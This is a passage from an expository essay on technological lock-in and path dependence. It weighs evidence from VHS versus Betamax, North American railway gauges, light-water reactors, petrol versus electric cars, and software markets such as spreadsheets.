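Picture quality also depended on tape speed, because a slower tape records for longer but gives a worse picture. Sony had chosen a cassette the size of a paperback, while JVC's was larger and held more tape. A VHS machine could therefore record for longer at the same speed, or run its tape faster for the same recording time. Comparing the two formats at their best picture settings ignores the recording time a buyer gave up by using those settings. JVC's staff disliked the worse picture on Matsushita's four-hour machine and called the machine a "bastardization" of VHS. JVC did not sell a four-hour model under its own brand until 1979, after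 the longer recording time had helped VHS take the lead.

### Recording time or better alliances?

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS won because buyers wanted longer recordings. A one-hour tape cannot hold a film. A 1974 trial by RCA supports this view. Before either format reached America, RCA tested 200 recorders of its own design with customers and concluded that a successful machine needed to record for at least two hours. In 1977 it asked Matsushita for a VCR that could record a football game. RCA's advertisements for the resulting VHS machine gave little more than its four-hour recording time and $1,000 price. Zenith undercut RCA with a $996 Beta machine, but a few months later Americans were buying more VHS recorders than Beta ones.

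The timing partly supports Liebowitz and Margolis. VHS took the lead while it could record for longer, and its share hardly rose in 1979, when Beta briefly had the longer recording time. But VHS didn't lose share that year either. They also overstate how quickly Beta lost. They put its world share at 12% by 1983, but that was Sony's share alone, and all the Beta makers together still had 25%.

Cusumano and colleagues give more weight to what the companies did. Sony began preparing its factories in 1974, before it asked other firms to adopt its format, so they had little left to negotiate. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused because it was still improving the machine. Sony also disliked making recorders for other companies to sell under their own names. JVC was willing to, and it promised machines to Hitachi even though it could make only two or three thousand a month,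 while Sony could make more than seven thousand. JVC also let its partners help develop the format.

By the end of 1976 JVC had recruited Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi to VHS. Matsushita, which publicly adopted VHS in January 1977, could make 100,000 recorders a month by 1978, more than all other Japanese manufacturers combined. It was large enough to supply RCA, which had turned JVC down for being too small. Zenith paid Sony $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita. General Electric and three other American brands then adopted VHS because they thought the format RCA supported would probably win.

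These two explanations overlap, because Betamax's short recording time was one reason RCA and Matsushita turned it down in 1974. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that buyers in separate countries all moved to VHS, which suggests they shared a preference. But VHS had the stronger sellers in each place. In 1976 the companies that would back VHS sold nearly 60% of colour televisions in Japan, against 37% for Beta's backers. In the United States the split was 49% to 41%. We therefore can't tell from the national results how far the move to VHS reflected what buyers wanted and how far it reflected what shops offered them.

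### How strong was the network effect?

Two econometric studies of the American market tried to measure how much buyers gained from choosing the more popular format. Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, found a significant network effect and estimated that Beta would probably have dominated the market in 1985 if Sony had sold its recorders aggressively at the start.

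Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, modeled how consumers choose and how producers set prices, and applied the model to the years from 1981 to 1988. Depending on the year, VHS's network advantage explained at least 70.3% to 86.8% of the logarithm of the ratio of VHS sales to Beta sales. For example, if VHS outsold Beta by four to one, removing the network advantage would reduce that ratio to about 1.5 to one at 70.3%, or 1.2 to one at 86.8%. Since Park's percentages are minimums, VHS's other advantages may have contributed even less.

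Park also found that in the early 1980s VHS's network advantage came mainly from its expected growth. People chose VHS for the network they thought it would have, as the American brands had in 1977.

Both studies have weaknesses. Clements and Ohashi note that both inferred the network effect from the number of recorders already in use, although buyers benefited mostly through the supply of films. *Measuring Network Effects in a Dynamic Environment* criticises them for treating demand as static, even though households that have just bought a recorder seldom need another and those without one can wait for prices to fall. Sales over time can also mislead, because if people had simply preferred VHS, its sales and the number of VHS machines in homes would both have risen even without a network effect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but it is much more certain that the network effect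 was large by the mid-1980s, given how suddenly Beta collapsed once recorded films became popular.

Neither study covers the period before 1978, when JVC found its partners and VHS caught up. Ohashi's data begin in the year VHS took the lead, and Park's begin when VHS already had 68% of production. The two studies are therefore much better evidence of how VHS's lead grew than of how it began.

They also cannot show that the worse format won. Suppose buyers at first favoured VHS by 1.5 to one because it recorded for longer, and the network effect raised this to four to one. Now suppose they at first favoured it by 1.5 to one only because more shops sold it. The network effect would be equally strong in both cases, but VHS could have been the worse product only in the second, and even then we would need evidence that Beta was better.

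### Applying the four tests

The outcome was contingent in David's sense, since different decisions could plausibly have led to a different standard. Sony could have licensed Hitachi in 1975 or offered to build machines for other companies, and Ohashi's estimates suggest that a bolder Sony could still have won after that. Japan's trade ministry also nearly changed the outcome. In 1976 it proposed that JVC adopt Betamax, since Sony already had a machine on sale, but the companies could not agree. Cusumano and colleagues stress that none of this was mere luck, and Betamax's short recording time did make partners harder to find.

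In the 1980s, adoption of a format clearly encouraged further adoption, but earlier the effect was too weak to protect Beta's lead. By the end of 1977, companies had made 619,000 Beta machines and 449,000 VHS machines. That lead of 170,000 was small compared with the total of about 240 million machines they would make by 1988. Most future buyers had not yet chosen a format, and the few who had were mainly recording television at home, so it mattered little to them which format other people owned.

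Park's simulations in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (2004) also found no critical mass beyond which the process became irreversible, although Sony's actual attempts to fight back interrupted it only temporarily. Arthur's model does have such a point, but it assumes that nobody owns the technologies, whereas VHS and Betamax both had owners who could cut prices and recruit allies. That supports Liebowitz and Margolis's objection to the model. But they expected an owner to invest in winning because it could recover the money afterwards, and JVC won by sharing its technology so freely that, according to NYU Stern, it earned little from its victory.

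The claim that the worse format won fails because Beta was not clearly better. Its picture was slightly better at most, and VHS recorded for longer during most of the years that mattered. Buyers moved towards VHS in 1977 and 1978, when the two formats were about equally common, so their choices are better evidence of quality than later ones. RCA's low prices and wide distribution also influenced those buyers, so their choices do not prove that VHS was better, but they give no support to the idea that it was worse.

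Switching costs also did not keep people from a better format when the choice was still open. A first-time buyer in 1977 had no tapes to abandon, and basic models of the two formats cost about the same. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that a Beta victory would have done little harm, since Beta could record for up to five hours by the early 1980s. On their scale, this makes the contest a plausible example of first-degree path dependence, in which early events determine which of two similar products wins and nobody loses much.

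Buyers did leave VHS when something clearly better came along. According to Dranove and Gandal's *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War* (2003), more than 70% of American households had a VHS recorder by the time the DVD arrived, and the DVD's makers were anxious to avoid another contest like the one between Beta and VHS. Inceoglu and Park (2010) note that the DVD spread even though far more films were available on VHS. Households could keep their VHS recorders and tapes after buying a DVD player, so they did not have to give up one network to join the other.

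## Are railway gauges, nuclear reactors and petrol cars stronger cases?

Keyboards and video recorders are cheap, and a household can replace one without coordinating with anyone else. Railways, power stations and cars use equipment that lasts for decades and has to work with other equipment, so a poor early choice could cost much more. Of these cases, railway gauge best shows that small events can settle a standard, but the resulting standard was at most slightly worse than its rivals. The possible losses are larger with reactors and cars, but there is also more disagreement about whether a better technology lost out.

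### How railways came to use different gauges

The standard railway gauge, measured between the inside faces of the two rails, is 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 mm). Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways*, traces it to the mining district near Newcastle, where most tracks were 4 feet 8 inches wide and the engineer George Stephenson made early experiments with steam locomotives. When Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway between 1826 and 1830, he added half an inch to that width to give the wheels more room. His main rivals for the contract had planned on 5 feet 6 inches because they saw a steam railway as a new engineering problem. Stephenson's son later told a parliamentary commission that his father had simply adopted the gauge already in use at home.

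Many American engineers visited the Liverpool line and copied it, but some learned from it only that rails should be about five feet apart. Between 1830 and 1832, American companies opened railways with four gauges that differed by at most 3½ inches. Engineers who hoped for faster trains and more powerful locomotives later introduced gauges of up to six feet. Hardly anyone worried about the variety, because most early lines connected a city with its hinterland or linked two waterways, and few people expected them to join into a network.

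The first company in a region usually let its chief engineer choose the gauge, and he kept to the one he had used before. The companies that followed copied their neighbours so that they could exchange wagons. The reason for the first choice could be trivial. The promoters of an Ohio railway, the Mad River and Lake Erie, reportedly liked the whistle of a New Jersey locomotive left unsold by a cancelled order, so they bought it and laid their track to fit, at 4 feet 10 inches. Two earlier Ohio railways had used other gauges, but this one was soon connected to Cincinnati, further lines joined it, and most of the state adopted its gauge. In the South, most of the first companies had adopted standard gauge, but the region settled on five feet because the merchants of Charleston, whose railway used that gauge, promoted a through route to the Mississippi.

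A few companies wanted their track to be incompatible. The promoters of the New York and Erie Railroad saw its six-foot track as a way to keep traffic from moving to lines in other states. By the mid-1860s the eastern half of the continent had nine gauge regions, and from an average point on the network a train could reach only 18% of North American track without meeting a change in track width, called a break of gauge.

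The history of railway gauges is better evidence of contingency than the story of any single market, because it contains something close to repeated trials. Regions with similar trains and similar needs settled on different gauges, depending on which line came first and which one grew. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) finds the same pattern in Britain, Continental Europe and Australia. In Puffert's computer model, railways are cells on a grid, and each railway's gauge depends on both its own preference and the gauges of its neighbours. The simulated continent usually divides into regions with different gauges, and the division changes with the preferences of the earliest lines and the order of construction.

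The trials were not independent, since British engineering influenced nearly all of them. Standard gauge also started far ahead, with 80% of North American mileage in the late 1830s, and it still had 55% in the early 1860s. Its eventual adoption across the continent therefore depended less on chance than the choice of gauge in Ohio or the South did. Puffert thinks the continent could conceivably have ended up with a different standard if a few key early lines had been built to other gauges.

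### What incompatible track cost, and how the South escaped

In the 1850s a break of gauge delayed through freight by a full day while labourers moved the cargo from one train to another. By the 1870s, railways could lift each wagon with a steam hoist and swap its wheels. But wagons on mismatched wheels had to run slowly, damaged the track and sometimes risked tipping over on curves. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, found that one southern railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, spent $33,355 on its breaks of gauge in 1885, which was 21% of its net income, excluding delays and lost business.

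As grain traffic from the Midwest to the coast grew, railway companies began converting to standard gauge. Most of the grain started and finished on standard gauge but crossed other gauges in Ohio or Ontario, so railways there had the most to gain. Two American companies paid a substantial share of the cost of a third rail across Ontario, which let standard-gauge trains use the wider track. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines in Ohio and New Jersey and converted them itself. A local railway that converts alone bears the whole cost while its neighbours receive part of the benefit, and both arrangements solved this problem.

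By the 1880s the South was the last large region that had not adopted the standard gauge. On 31 May 1886 its railways stopped running trains, and over the next 36 hours workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new width, 4 feet 9 inches, was close enough to the standard for trains to pass freely. By 1890 a train could reach 90% of the continent's track from an average starting point.

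Gross measured how this affected trade, using freight records for 52 routes from northern ports to inland southern cities. Steamships served the same routes and had never faced a break of gauge, so Gross could compare rail with sea before and after the change. A break added the same cost to every trip, so it mattered more on short routes. On the shortest quarter of the routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40% to 56%. On the longest quarter it fell from 23% to 19%, a difference that could be chance. The estimated gain disappeared at roughly 700 to 750 miles.

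However, total shipments did not measurably grow, and freight rates did not change. Southern railways and steamship companies belonged to a cartel that fixed rates, so the railways kept the savings. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, the largest southern railway, had risen 17 percentage points more than expected from the railway market as a whole. Shippers who switched to rail at an unchanged price presumably valued the faster service, but the records, which end in 1890, show no large gain to the southern economy. Competition might have produced one by lowering rates.

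The cartel may also have made the conversion possible. In Gross's model, an inland railway that converts alone loses money, because it creates a second break of gauge on the way to its own customers. Converting together is profitable, but if the others wait, each railway does better to wait too. The cartel let its members agree on a date, and its fixed rates let them recover the cost. As Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, the inefficiency created a chance of profit and businessmen organised to collect it. But they did so through a cartel, a form of organisation that Congress outlawed four years later.

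The low cost of switching also helped. Most of the money spent building a railway had gone into the roadbed, which didn't need to change. Puffert puts the cost of converting southern track and equipment at about $150 a mile. The Cincinnati company spent 1.6 times as much on conversion as its breaks of gauge had cost it each year, so it would have recovered the money in about nineteen months. Breaks of gauge have lasted elsewhere, including within India and Australia and at many national borders. Puffert's book *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* describes these as expensive burdens on commerce. He suggests they have lasted because traffic there may be too light to justify the cost of conversion, and because railways belonging to different states may be unable to strike the kind of bargain that American companies did.

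### Was the winning gauge worse?

Most of the engineers Puffert interviewed at two American railway associations would prefer a wider gauge today, but they thought the gains would be small. Gross lists the usual reasons for preferring wider track as speed, stability and carrying capacity. Published estimates of the best width range from slightly more than the present gauge to at least six feet. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway concluded in 1872 that its wider gauge of 5 feet 6 inches had delivered none of the technical advantages its engineers had promised. When companies were choosing a standard gauge, engineers rarely discussed which was best, and none suggested that this should affect the choice.

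The larger loss came from having several gauges for half a century, and this comes closer to remediable error than QWERTY or VHS did. In January 1832 an unsigned article in the *American Rail-Road Journal* predicted that the new lines would soon meet, that their different widths would cause endless transfers and delays, and that a law in two or three states or an agreement among a few large companies could prevent this. Hardly any track existed yet, so agreement would have cost very little. But one accurate forecast in a trade paper falls short of knowledge that investors could have relied on, and Puffert blames poor foresight more than market failure. He adds that the costs continued after everyone had learned better, which ignorance alone does not explain.

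### Did submarines decide the design of power stations?

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both jobs. Ordinary water absorbs some neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium. Graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorb fewer, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium. More than four in five of the world's power reactors are now light-water reactors. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, points out that nobody could have predicted this in the first years of civilian nuclear power, when gas-cooled reactors seemed about to dominate.

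The economist Robin Cowan set out the standard explanation in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). The US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and under Admiral Hyman Rickover it funded a design that used pressurised ordinary water. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in 1955. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, to match the British and Soviet programmes, the naval design was the one ready to build, and the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began producing electricity in 1957. Power stations on land thus came to use this design partly because it was compact, which matters much less on land than in a submarine.

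The United States then widened light water's lead by offering European utilities loans and guaranteed supplies of enriched uranium if they bought American designs. In the mid-1960s the manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices. They lost heavily on them, but the sales persuaded other utilities that light water was ready and cheap. American utilities then ordered 218 nuclear plants, according to *History of Technology Policy*, a study of how far the government steered the industry. Each order gave suppliers, operators and regulators more experience with light water, while a utility considering gas or heavy water had fewer working plants to learn from.

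Liebowitz and Margolis expect such early losses to help the better technology, but General Electric and Westinghouse could bear them because they were large companies and the Navy had already paid to develop the design. The episode suggests that such investment may widen an existing lead as easily as correct it.

It is uncertain how much experience itself reinforced light water's lead. American plants became more expensive to build during the 1970s, partly because they grew larger and safety rules became stricter, although learning is supposed to make a technology cheaper. Light water could still have gained on its rivals if their costs would also have risen, but too few rival reactors were built in the United States to find out.

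### The dispute over the rival reactors

Cowan reported that engineers considered light water inferior, and the other designs did have advantages. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors run hotter and turn about 41% of their heat into electricity, compared with about 33% for a light-water plant. Canada's heavy-water reactors can be refuelled without shutting down, and in the 1970s and 1980s they were often among the most reliable in the world. Neither advantage shows which kind of plant produces cheaper electricity. Gas-cooled reactors are bulky and costly to build, and heavy water is expensive. Britain ordered its first commercial advanced gas-cooled station, Dungeness B, in 1965, but it did not generate power until 1983.

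The countries that knew the alternatives to light-water reactors best mostly gave them up. The French government was proud of the country's own gas-graphite reactors, but it changed to light water in 1969, and the state utility supported the change because it expected lower costs. Britain chose light water for the station it opened in 1995. These decisions count against the idea that an obviously better technology had lost. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened if every design had received equal support from the start, because light water had by then benefited from years of American spending. Canada and India kept building heavy-water reactors, so adopting the minority design was at least feasible for a country willing to support it.

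Even if the rivals were better, governments made most of the choices. They paid for the research, controlled the uranium, limited the owners' liability for accidents and, in Britain and France, owned the utilities. Military aims shaped the competing designs too, since Britain built its first gas-cooled reactors to produce plutonium for weapons as well as electricity. Cowan and Nuclear Engineering International both attribute light water's success largely to factors outside the technology. Reactors are therefore a reasonable example of lock-in but a doubtful one of market failure. They are also a reason to be cautious about public planning as the remedy, because a procurement decision by one branch of the military may have had more lasting influence than the choices of many separate buyers would have.

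The nuclear industry has not moved away from its dominant reactor design. Reactors run for forty years or more, few are ordered, and a new design must satisfy regulators whose rules were developed for the old one. Gas-cooled and other designs are attracting new interest, but no one has yet shown at commercial scale that the industry would be better off if it had switched to one of them.

### Why petrol beat electricity and steam

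In 1900 only about 20% of the cars made in the United States had petrol engines, and the rest ran on electricity or steam. Steam cars were powerful, but they took time to start from cold and needed frequent water. The 1914 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease came too late to be the main cause of their decline, though some writing on path dependence blames it because towns removed the horse troughs from which drivers refilled their boilers. By then Ford was making more than 200,000 petrol cars a year, while Stanley, the best-known maker of steam cars, made fewer than a thousand.

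Electric cars were more serious rivals. They were quiet and clean, and they did not need a hand crank, as petrol cars did until Cadillac introduced the electric starter in 1912. The economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen studied why electric cars lost, using data on more than 36,000 American passenger car models from 1895 to 1942. They describe the results in the Scientific American article *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. Electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not after the researchers adjusted for performance. The electric cars were light and small, and in the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. Their makers struggled to find places to sell them because few homes outside the cities had electricity. Private utilities found households unprofitable to connect, and even in the early 1930s most American homes had a poor supply or none.

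Car makers therefore settled on petrol under the conditions of the early 1900s, and Taalbi and Nielsen think the industry was locked in by the 1910s. Car makers did not go back to electric cars when the grid spread, because Ford's mass production had cut the price of a Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by 1925. Every petrol car on the road also made it more worthwhile to sell fuel or open a repair shop nearby.

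Using their statistical model, Taalbi and Nielsen found that if the grid had grown at the same pace but 15 or 20 years earlier, this would have been enough to tip the balance towards electric cars, especially in large cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports their estimate that electric cars would have had 68% to 79% of the market with a grid 20 years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen consider a divided market most likely, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. Taalbi acknowledges in ECD Online's *Why were early electric cars market failures?* that electric cars were also slow.

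The study gives good reason to believe that the grid mattered, but much less reason to trust a share as precise as 68% to 79%. That estimate takes a relationship observed in a market that petrol came to dominate and applies it to a hypothetical one in which petrol lost, and nobody knows how petrol companies would have responded. Places with early electricity were also cities, where short trips and good roads would have favoured electric cars even if charging had been equally easy everywhere.

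An earlier grid also differs in kind from the small events in Arthur's model, because wiring a continent two decades sooner would have changed costs for every buyer and manufacturer. The case fits the definition of path dependence, since the order in which petrol cars and household electricity arrived affected the outcome, but it gives little support to the idea that luck among the first few thousand buyers decided it.

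The long survival of petrol cars does not prove that people were stuck with a worse car either. Lead batteries remained heavy and held little energy, so a driver in 1960 who wanted to cross the country had good reason to buy petrol. But it is especially hard to judge the electric car after it stopped improving, because a larger market might have funded better batteries sooner. The clearest loss is the extra carbon dioxide, which buyers in 1910 did not consider. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that emissions per mile in 1940 would have been up to 75% lower in the alternative history. This is second-degree path dependence on Liebowitz and Margolis's scale.

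### The return of the electric car

In 2025 one in four new cars sold worldwide was electric, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The share was about 97% in Norway, almost 55% in China and just under 10% in the United States. The agency's mid-year update, *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026), forecast a worldwide share of 29% for 2026. In China, electric and other "new energy" vehicles made up 64.3% of new car sales in October 2026, according to industry data reported in Global Times' *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026).

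These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. Battery-only cars made up 65% of electric sales in 2025, or about 16% of all new cars. Because cars last a long time, only about 5% of those on the road were electric. Growth has also slowed. Haberler's *Dünyada elektrikli araç satışı ekimde 2,09 milyonla yıllık yüzde 8 arttı* (2026), a Turkish news report, puts sales in the first ten months of 2026 at 17.5 million, 5% more than a year earlier, after growth of 20% in 2025.

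The change depended on progress outside the car industry. Makers of portable electronics created the first large market for lithium-ion batteries in the 1990s, which in effect let battery technology improve while it was shut out of the car market. The price of battery packs then fell by roughly 90% between 2010 and the mid-2020s.

Government policy also did much to spread battery cars. Norway exempted them from purchase tax, the European Union tightened its emission standards, and China paid people to trade in old cars. Sales often fell when support ended. US sales were 45% lower in the last quarter of 2025 than a year before, after tax credits ended, and New Zealand's fell by 70% in 2024 when its discount ended. Nielsen had warned in Anthropocene Magazine (2021) that stop-and-go policies leave buyers and producers afraid to invest in a technology that might not survive. Cheap Chinese models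 have made support less important in some poorer countries, though most of the fast-growing markets there still offer tax or import relief.

Feedback now favours electric cars too. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (Delacrétaz, Lanz and van Dijk, 2021) found a pattern consistent with network effects between charging stations and car sales in data from 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017. But a driver who can charge at home needs few public chargers for daily trips, so the first people in a town to buy an electric car did not have to wait for others to buy one.

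In 2021 Taalbi and Nielsen were troubled by reports that only 30% of cars would be electric by 2050. The IEA now projects as many as 510 million electric vehicles by 2035 without new policies. That is close to 30% of the number of cars on the road today, and fifteen years earlier than those reports forecast. The IEA also expects that sales of combustion-engine cars will never return to their 2017 peak. Petrol cars' hundred years of dominance was evidently a poor guide to how long that dominance would continue once a good substitute existed, although the carbon dioxide they emitted will stay in the atmosphere long after they are gone.

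### How the three cases compare

| Test | Railway gauge | Light-water reactors | Petrol cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the early choice contingent? | Yes, since similar regions chose differently | Yes, but governments made it | Partly, through the late arrival of the grid |
| Did adoption feed on itself? | Yes, strongly between neighbouring lines | Probably, with help from subsidies | Yes, through fuel, repairs and mass production |
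| Was the loser better for users? | Slightly, at most | Disputed | Perhaps in cities, not for touring |
| Would switching have been worth the cost? | Yes for ending mixed gauges, doubtful for wider track | Unknown | Doubtful before modern batteries, increasingly yes now |

None of the three clearly passes all four tests for inefficient lock-in to the technology that won. The mix of American railway gauges comes closest. It was costly, and cheap to fix once companies could cooperate. It disappeared within about twenty years of the first serious effort to remove it.

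Both escapes took an outside shock, as David's definition of lock-in requires. The shock was growth in long-distance trade for the railways, and better batteries together with climate policy for cars. Old and new equipment could also work side by side for a while. The Erie Railroad laid a third rail so that its six-foot locomotives could run until they wore out, and electric cars use the same roads as petrol cars. India's and Australia's railways show that gauges can stay fragmented for well over a century when separate owners have to agree on a shared standard and pay for it. How long lock-in lasts therefore seems to depend less on how long a technology has dominated than on whether its users can leave one at a time or be organised to leave together.

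## How common is lock-in to an inferior technology?

None of the famous cases clearly passes all four tests for inefficient lock-in, and Liebowitz and Margolis think this is no coincidence. They wrote in 1995 that nobody had convincingly documented a remediable error persisting in a market. Their book *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999) extended the argument to software, and in *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case* they reported finding "no known real-world instances" of lock-in.

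The strength of the claim that lock-in is rare depends on which costs count. In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis included the effort of getting users to agree. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) instead defined a market as locked in if the benefits of a better product would exceed every cost except that of coordination. By that definition, the southern American railways were locked in to their gauge before 1886, because none could profitably convert alone. They managed to agree on a change, so the example is only weak evidence against the claim. The 1998 paper also limited the claim to private markets and acknowledged that less is known about other settings.

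### How a sponsor can end lock-in

Sceptics expect few cases mainly because a better technology creates wealth, so somebody can profit by helping people switch to it. Arthur's table of payoffs shows roughly how much a sponsor could spend. Suppose that someone owns B, that a hundred people will adopt either A or B, and that each person's payoff is fixed at the time of adoption. The first ten would get 10 from A but only 4 from B, so the owner must pay them 6 each to choose B. The next ten would get 7 from B, so they need 3 each. The ten after that would get 10 from either and need no payment. The owner has now spent 90, and B is better than A for everyone who follows. The next ten will pay up to 3 each for B, the ten after them up to 6, and so on to the last ten, who will pay up to 21. The owner can therefore collect up to 840.

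An owner of A could offer discounts too, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that free riders and holdouts may be obstacles. But B creates more wealth in total, so its owner can win even if it captures a smaller share of the gains than A's owner does.

Sponsors can also attract users by means other than low prices. They can rent out a machine, so that customers can return it if few others adopt it, or offer a guarantee, which also shifts that risk to the seller. Converters let users keep much of what they already have. In 1987, Borland launched its spreadsheet Quattro at a lower price than the market leader, Lotus 1-2-3, and made it compatible with 1-2-3.

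A sponsor can fail by arriving too late. If A already has fifty users when B's owner arrives, the next adopter gets 15 from A, and B's owner must spend 260 subsidizing the first forty customers before B can compete on its own. The owner would need more than eighty new adopters to break even, more than the market has had so far. Sponsorship therefore works best in a young or fast-growing market, such as the one for video recorders in 1977. A late sponsor in a mature market may lose money even if B is much better.

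The mechanism also requires the network to have an owner. Lewin explains that an owner has a reason to consider the benefit that each new member brings to the others, and can set the price of joining accordingly. Nobody has that reason when a network has no owner, as with a language. Even an owner cannot easily charge for benefits that go to third parties, such as the lower carbon emissions from an electric car. Some people who would benefit may not have been born when the choice is made, or may not yet know that they have a stake in it. David points out that coordinating with them is a different problem from organising an escape from lock-in later.

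Finally, someone has to know that B is better, or nobody will see a profit in sponsoring it. The owner of a worse technology may also be richer or have government backing, as the makers of light-water reactors did. The argument from profit is a good reason to expect few lasting errors where rival products have owners, customers buy often and the market is growing, but a much weaker one elsewhere.

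### Reviews and market leaders in software

Software met all those conditions in the 1980s and 1990s, and it was also thought to have strong network effects. Liebowitz and Margolis compared market shares with reviews in computer magazines. They counted how often reviewers named each program the best, and they rescaled any scores the magazines gave so that the top program always received 10.

*Major Markets*, a chapter of their 1999 book, covers spreadsheets. Companies build small programs called macros into their spreadsheets, and a new product may not run them, so one might expect users to keep the product they have. The first leader, VisiCalc, cost $250. Lotus 1-2-3 arrived in January 1983 at $495, reviewers immediately judged it better, and by October it was outselling VisiCalc. Microsoft's Excel reached the PC in late 1987. In about ten years of comparative reviews, 1-2-3 won only once,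 and Excel overtook it in the early 1990s. Excel did not win by being cheaper, since the average prices that Lotus and Microsoft received were similar until 1996.

Liebowitz and Margolis also looked for tipping, the point at which a product's popularity starts to speed up its growth. If network effects were strong, Excel should have grown slowly while it was small and faster once it was large, but its share rose steadily. They concluded that network effects either mattered little in this market or worked in a more complicated way. Mayo and Young (1993), in *Product Strategies for Packaged Software*, analysed spreadsheet prices from 1985 to 1992 and found strong network effects. If they are right, Excel is a good example of quality overcoming a popular rival. If network effects were weak, there was little lock-in to overcome, and the case is weaker evidence about the theory.

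Events outside the spreadsheet market also helped Excel overtake 1-2-3. Excel was built for a graphical screen and needed the Windows operating system, which became a success only with version 3.0 in 1990. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves wonder whether Lotus would have lost its lead without Windows and office suites. This fits David's view that lock-in ends only after an outside shock. In 1986, before the shock, *PC Magazine* wrote that SuperCalc 4 would replace 1-2-3 if buyers chose rationally, but SuperCalc never did. Quattro also earned better reviews than 1-2-3 for several years without overtaking it, although 1-2-3's lead in units sold fell from about 7:1 to 2:1. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people leaving 1-2-3 had good reason to choose the best program over the second best.

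### Quality and network effects in nineteen markets

*Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009) is the most systematic attempt to find out how often the better product takes the lead. It covers 19 markets, mostly for software, over periods between the early 1980s and 1999. Two trained raters read magazine reviews of the products and converted the wording into quality scores from 2 to 10. The researchers measured the size of a product's network by its market share over the previous three years, because they estimated that people replaced their software about that often.

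Leadership changed at least once in 17 of the 19 markets. The researchers compared products in pairs and found 34 occasions on which the smaller of the two became the larger. In 23 of these, the smaller product had overtaken its rival in quality in the same year or a few years earlier, with the delay varying by market. In another seven, it had already been the better product, and in four, quality did not explain the change. So quality favoured the new leader in 30 of the 34 cases (88%).

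| Market | Change of leader | Years from better reviews to larger share |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | Mosaic to Netscape to Explorer | 1 |
| Personal finance | Managing Your Money to Quicken | 2 |
| Spreadsheets | Lotus 1-2-3 to Excel | 4 |
| Desktop publishing on the Mac | PageMaker to QuarkXPress | 4 |
| Network operating systems | NetWare to Windows NT | 5 |

The delays were generally longer for products whose users exchange files or need to communicate, as one would expect if network effects slow change without preventing it. Tellis and colleagues also argue that network effects can help the better product. If some buyers follow reviews and others copy their colleagues, the copiers gradually learn from those who chose well.

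But the figure of 88% covers only products that gained the lead, and the theory of lock-in is about better products that fail to gain it. The study also includes ten cases in which a smaller product became the better one but did not overtake its rival. Six of these involved small brands or brief advantages, and in the other four the data may have ended too soon. If we add the 23 successes, the smaller product took the larger share in about 70% of the 33 cases in which it moved ahead in quality.

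This count also leaves out the clearest form of lock-in, in which a product is better than its rival throughout the period but always sells less, because neither the lead in quality nor the lead in market share switches. Tellis and colleagues say that where the lead in market share did not switch, the smaller product generally stayed worse, but they do not say how many exceptions there were. The average lead of 3.8 years also underestimates how long leaders last, because the data cover only four years in some markets and cut short any lead that continued afterwards.

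### How well do reviews measure quality?

Both studies depend on magazine reviewers, who tested a program for a short time and often had better computers than their readers. One magazine in 1988 gave Excel the lowest mark for speed and the highest for practicality. The two studies also differ on when Excel became the better program. Liebowitz and Margolis quote reviewers who preferred it from late 1987, while Tellis and colleagues score it below 1-2-3 until 1989, and the choice of date changes the measured delay by a year or two. Reviews also cannot measure how good a program would have become with more users and money.

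Popularity may also have influenced the scores. Tellis and colleagues gave their raters a scale whose top mark was headed "A market leader that offers exceptional performance". They tested for this problem and found that a product's quality score helped to predict its market share a year later, but its share did not help to predict its score. This is reasonable evidence against a strong short-term bias, but it does not rule out a slower process in which the leader's profits pay for improvements. The marketing scholars Brown and Morgan suggested that Microsoft improved its early web browser this way.

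The journal published five commentaries with the article. In one, *Both Network Effects and Quality Are Important*, Rossi (2009) objected to the conclusion that quality mattered more. In the regression he trusted most, the coefficient for network size was almost twice the one for quality, though the two were on different scales. Tellis and colleagues replied by putting them on a common scale, which gave 0.345 for quality and 0.197 for the network. The network effect is smaller on that scale but still large. In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) confirmed with data on American video games from 1995 to 2007 that both matter, and found that their influence varied over the life of a product generation.

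Price, advertising and distribution could also explain some of the results. Microsoft could bundle its programs with new computers, for example, which may have helped Excel and Word. But FEE, a free-market foundation, notes in its review of the 1999 book that many of Microsoft's applications succeeded first on Apple's Macintosh, where Microsoft had no such advantage. Microsoft Money also failed to overtake Quicken despite Microsoft's resources. Bundling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

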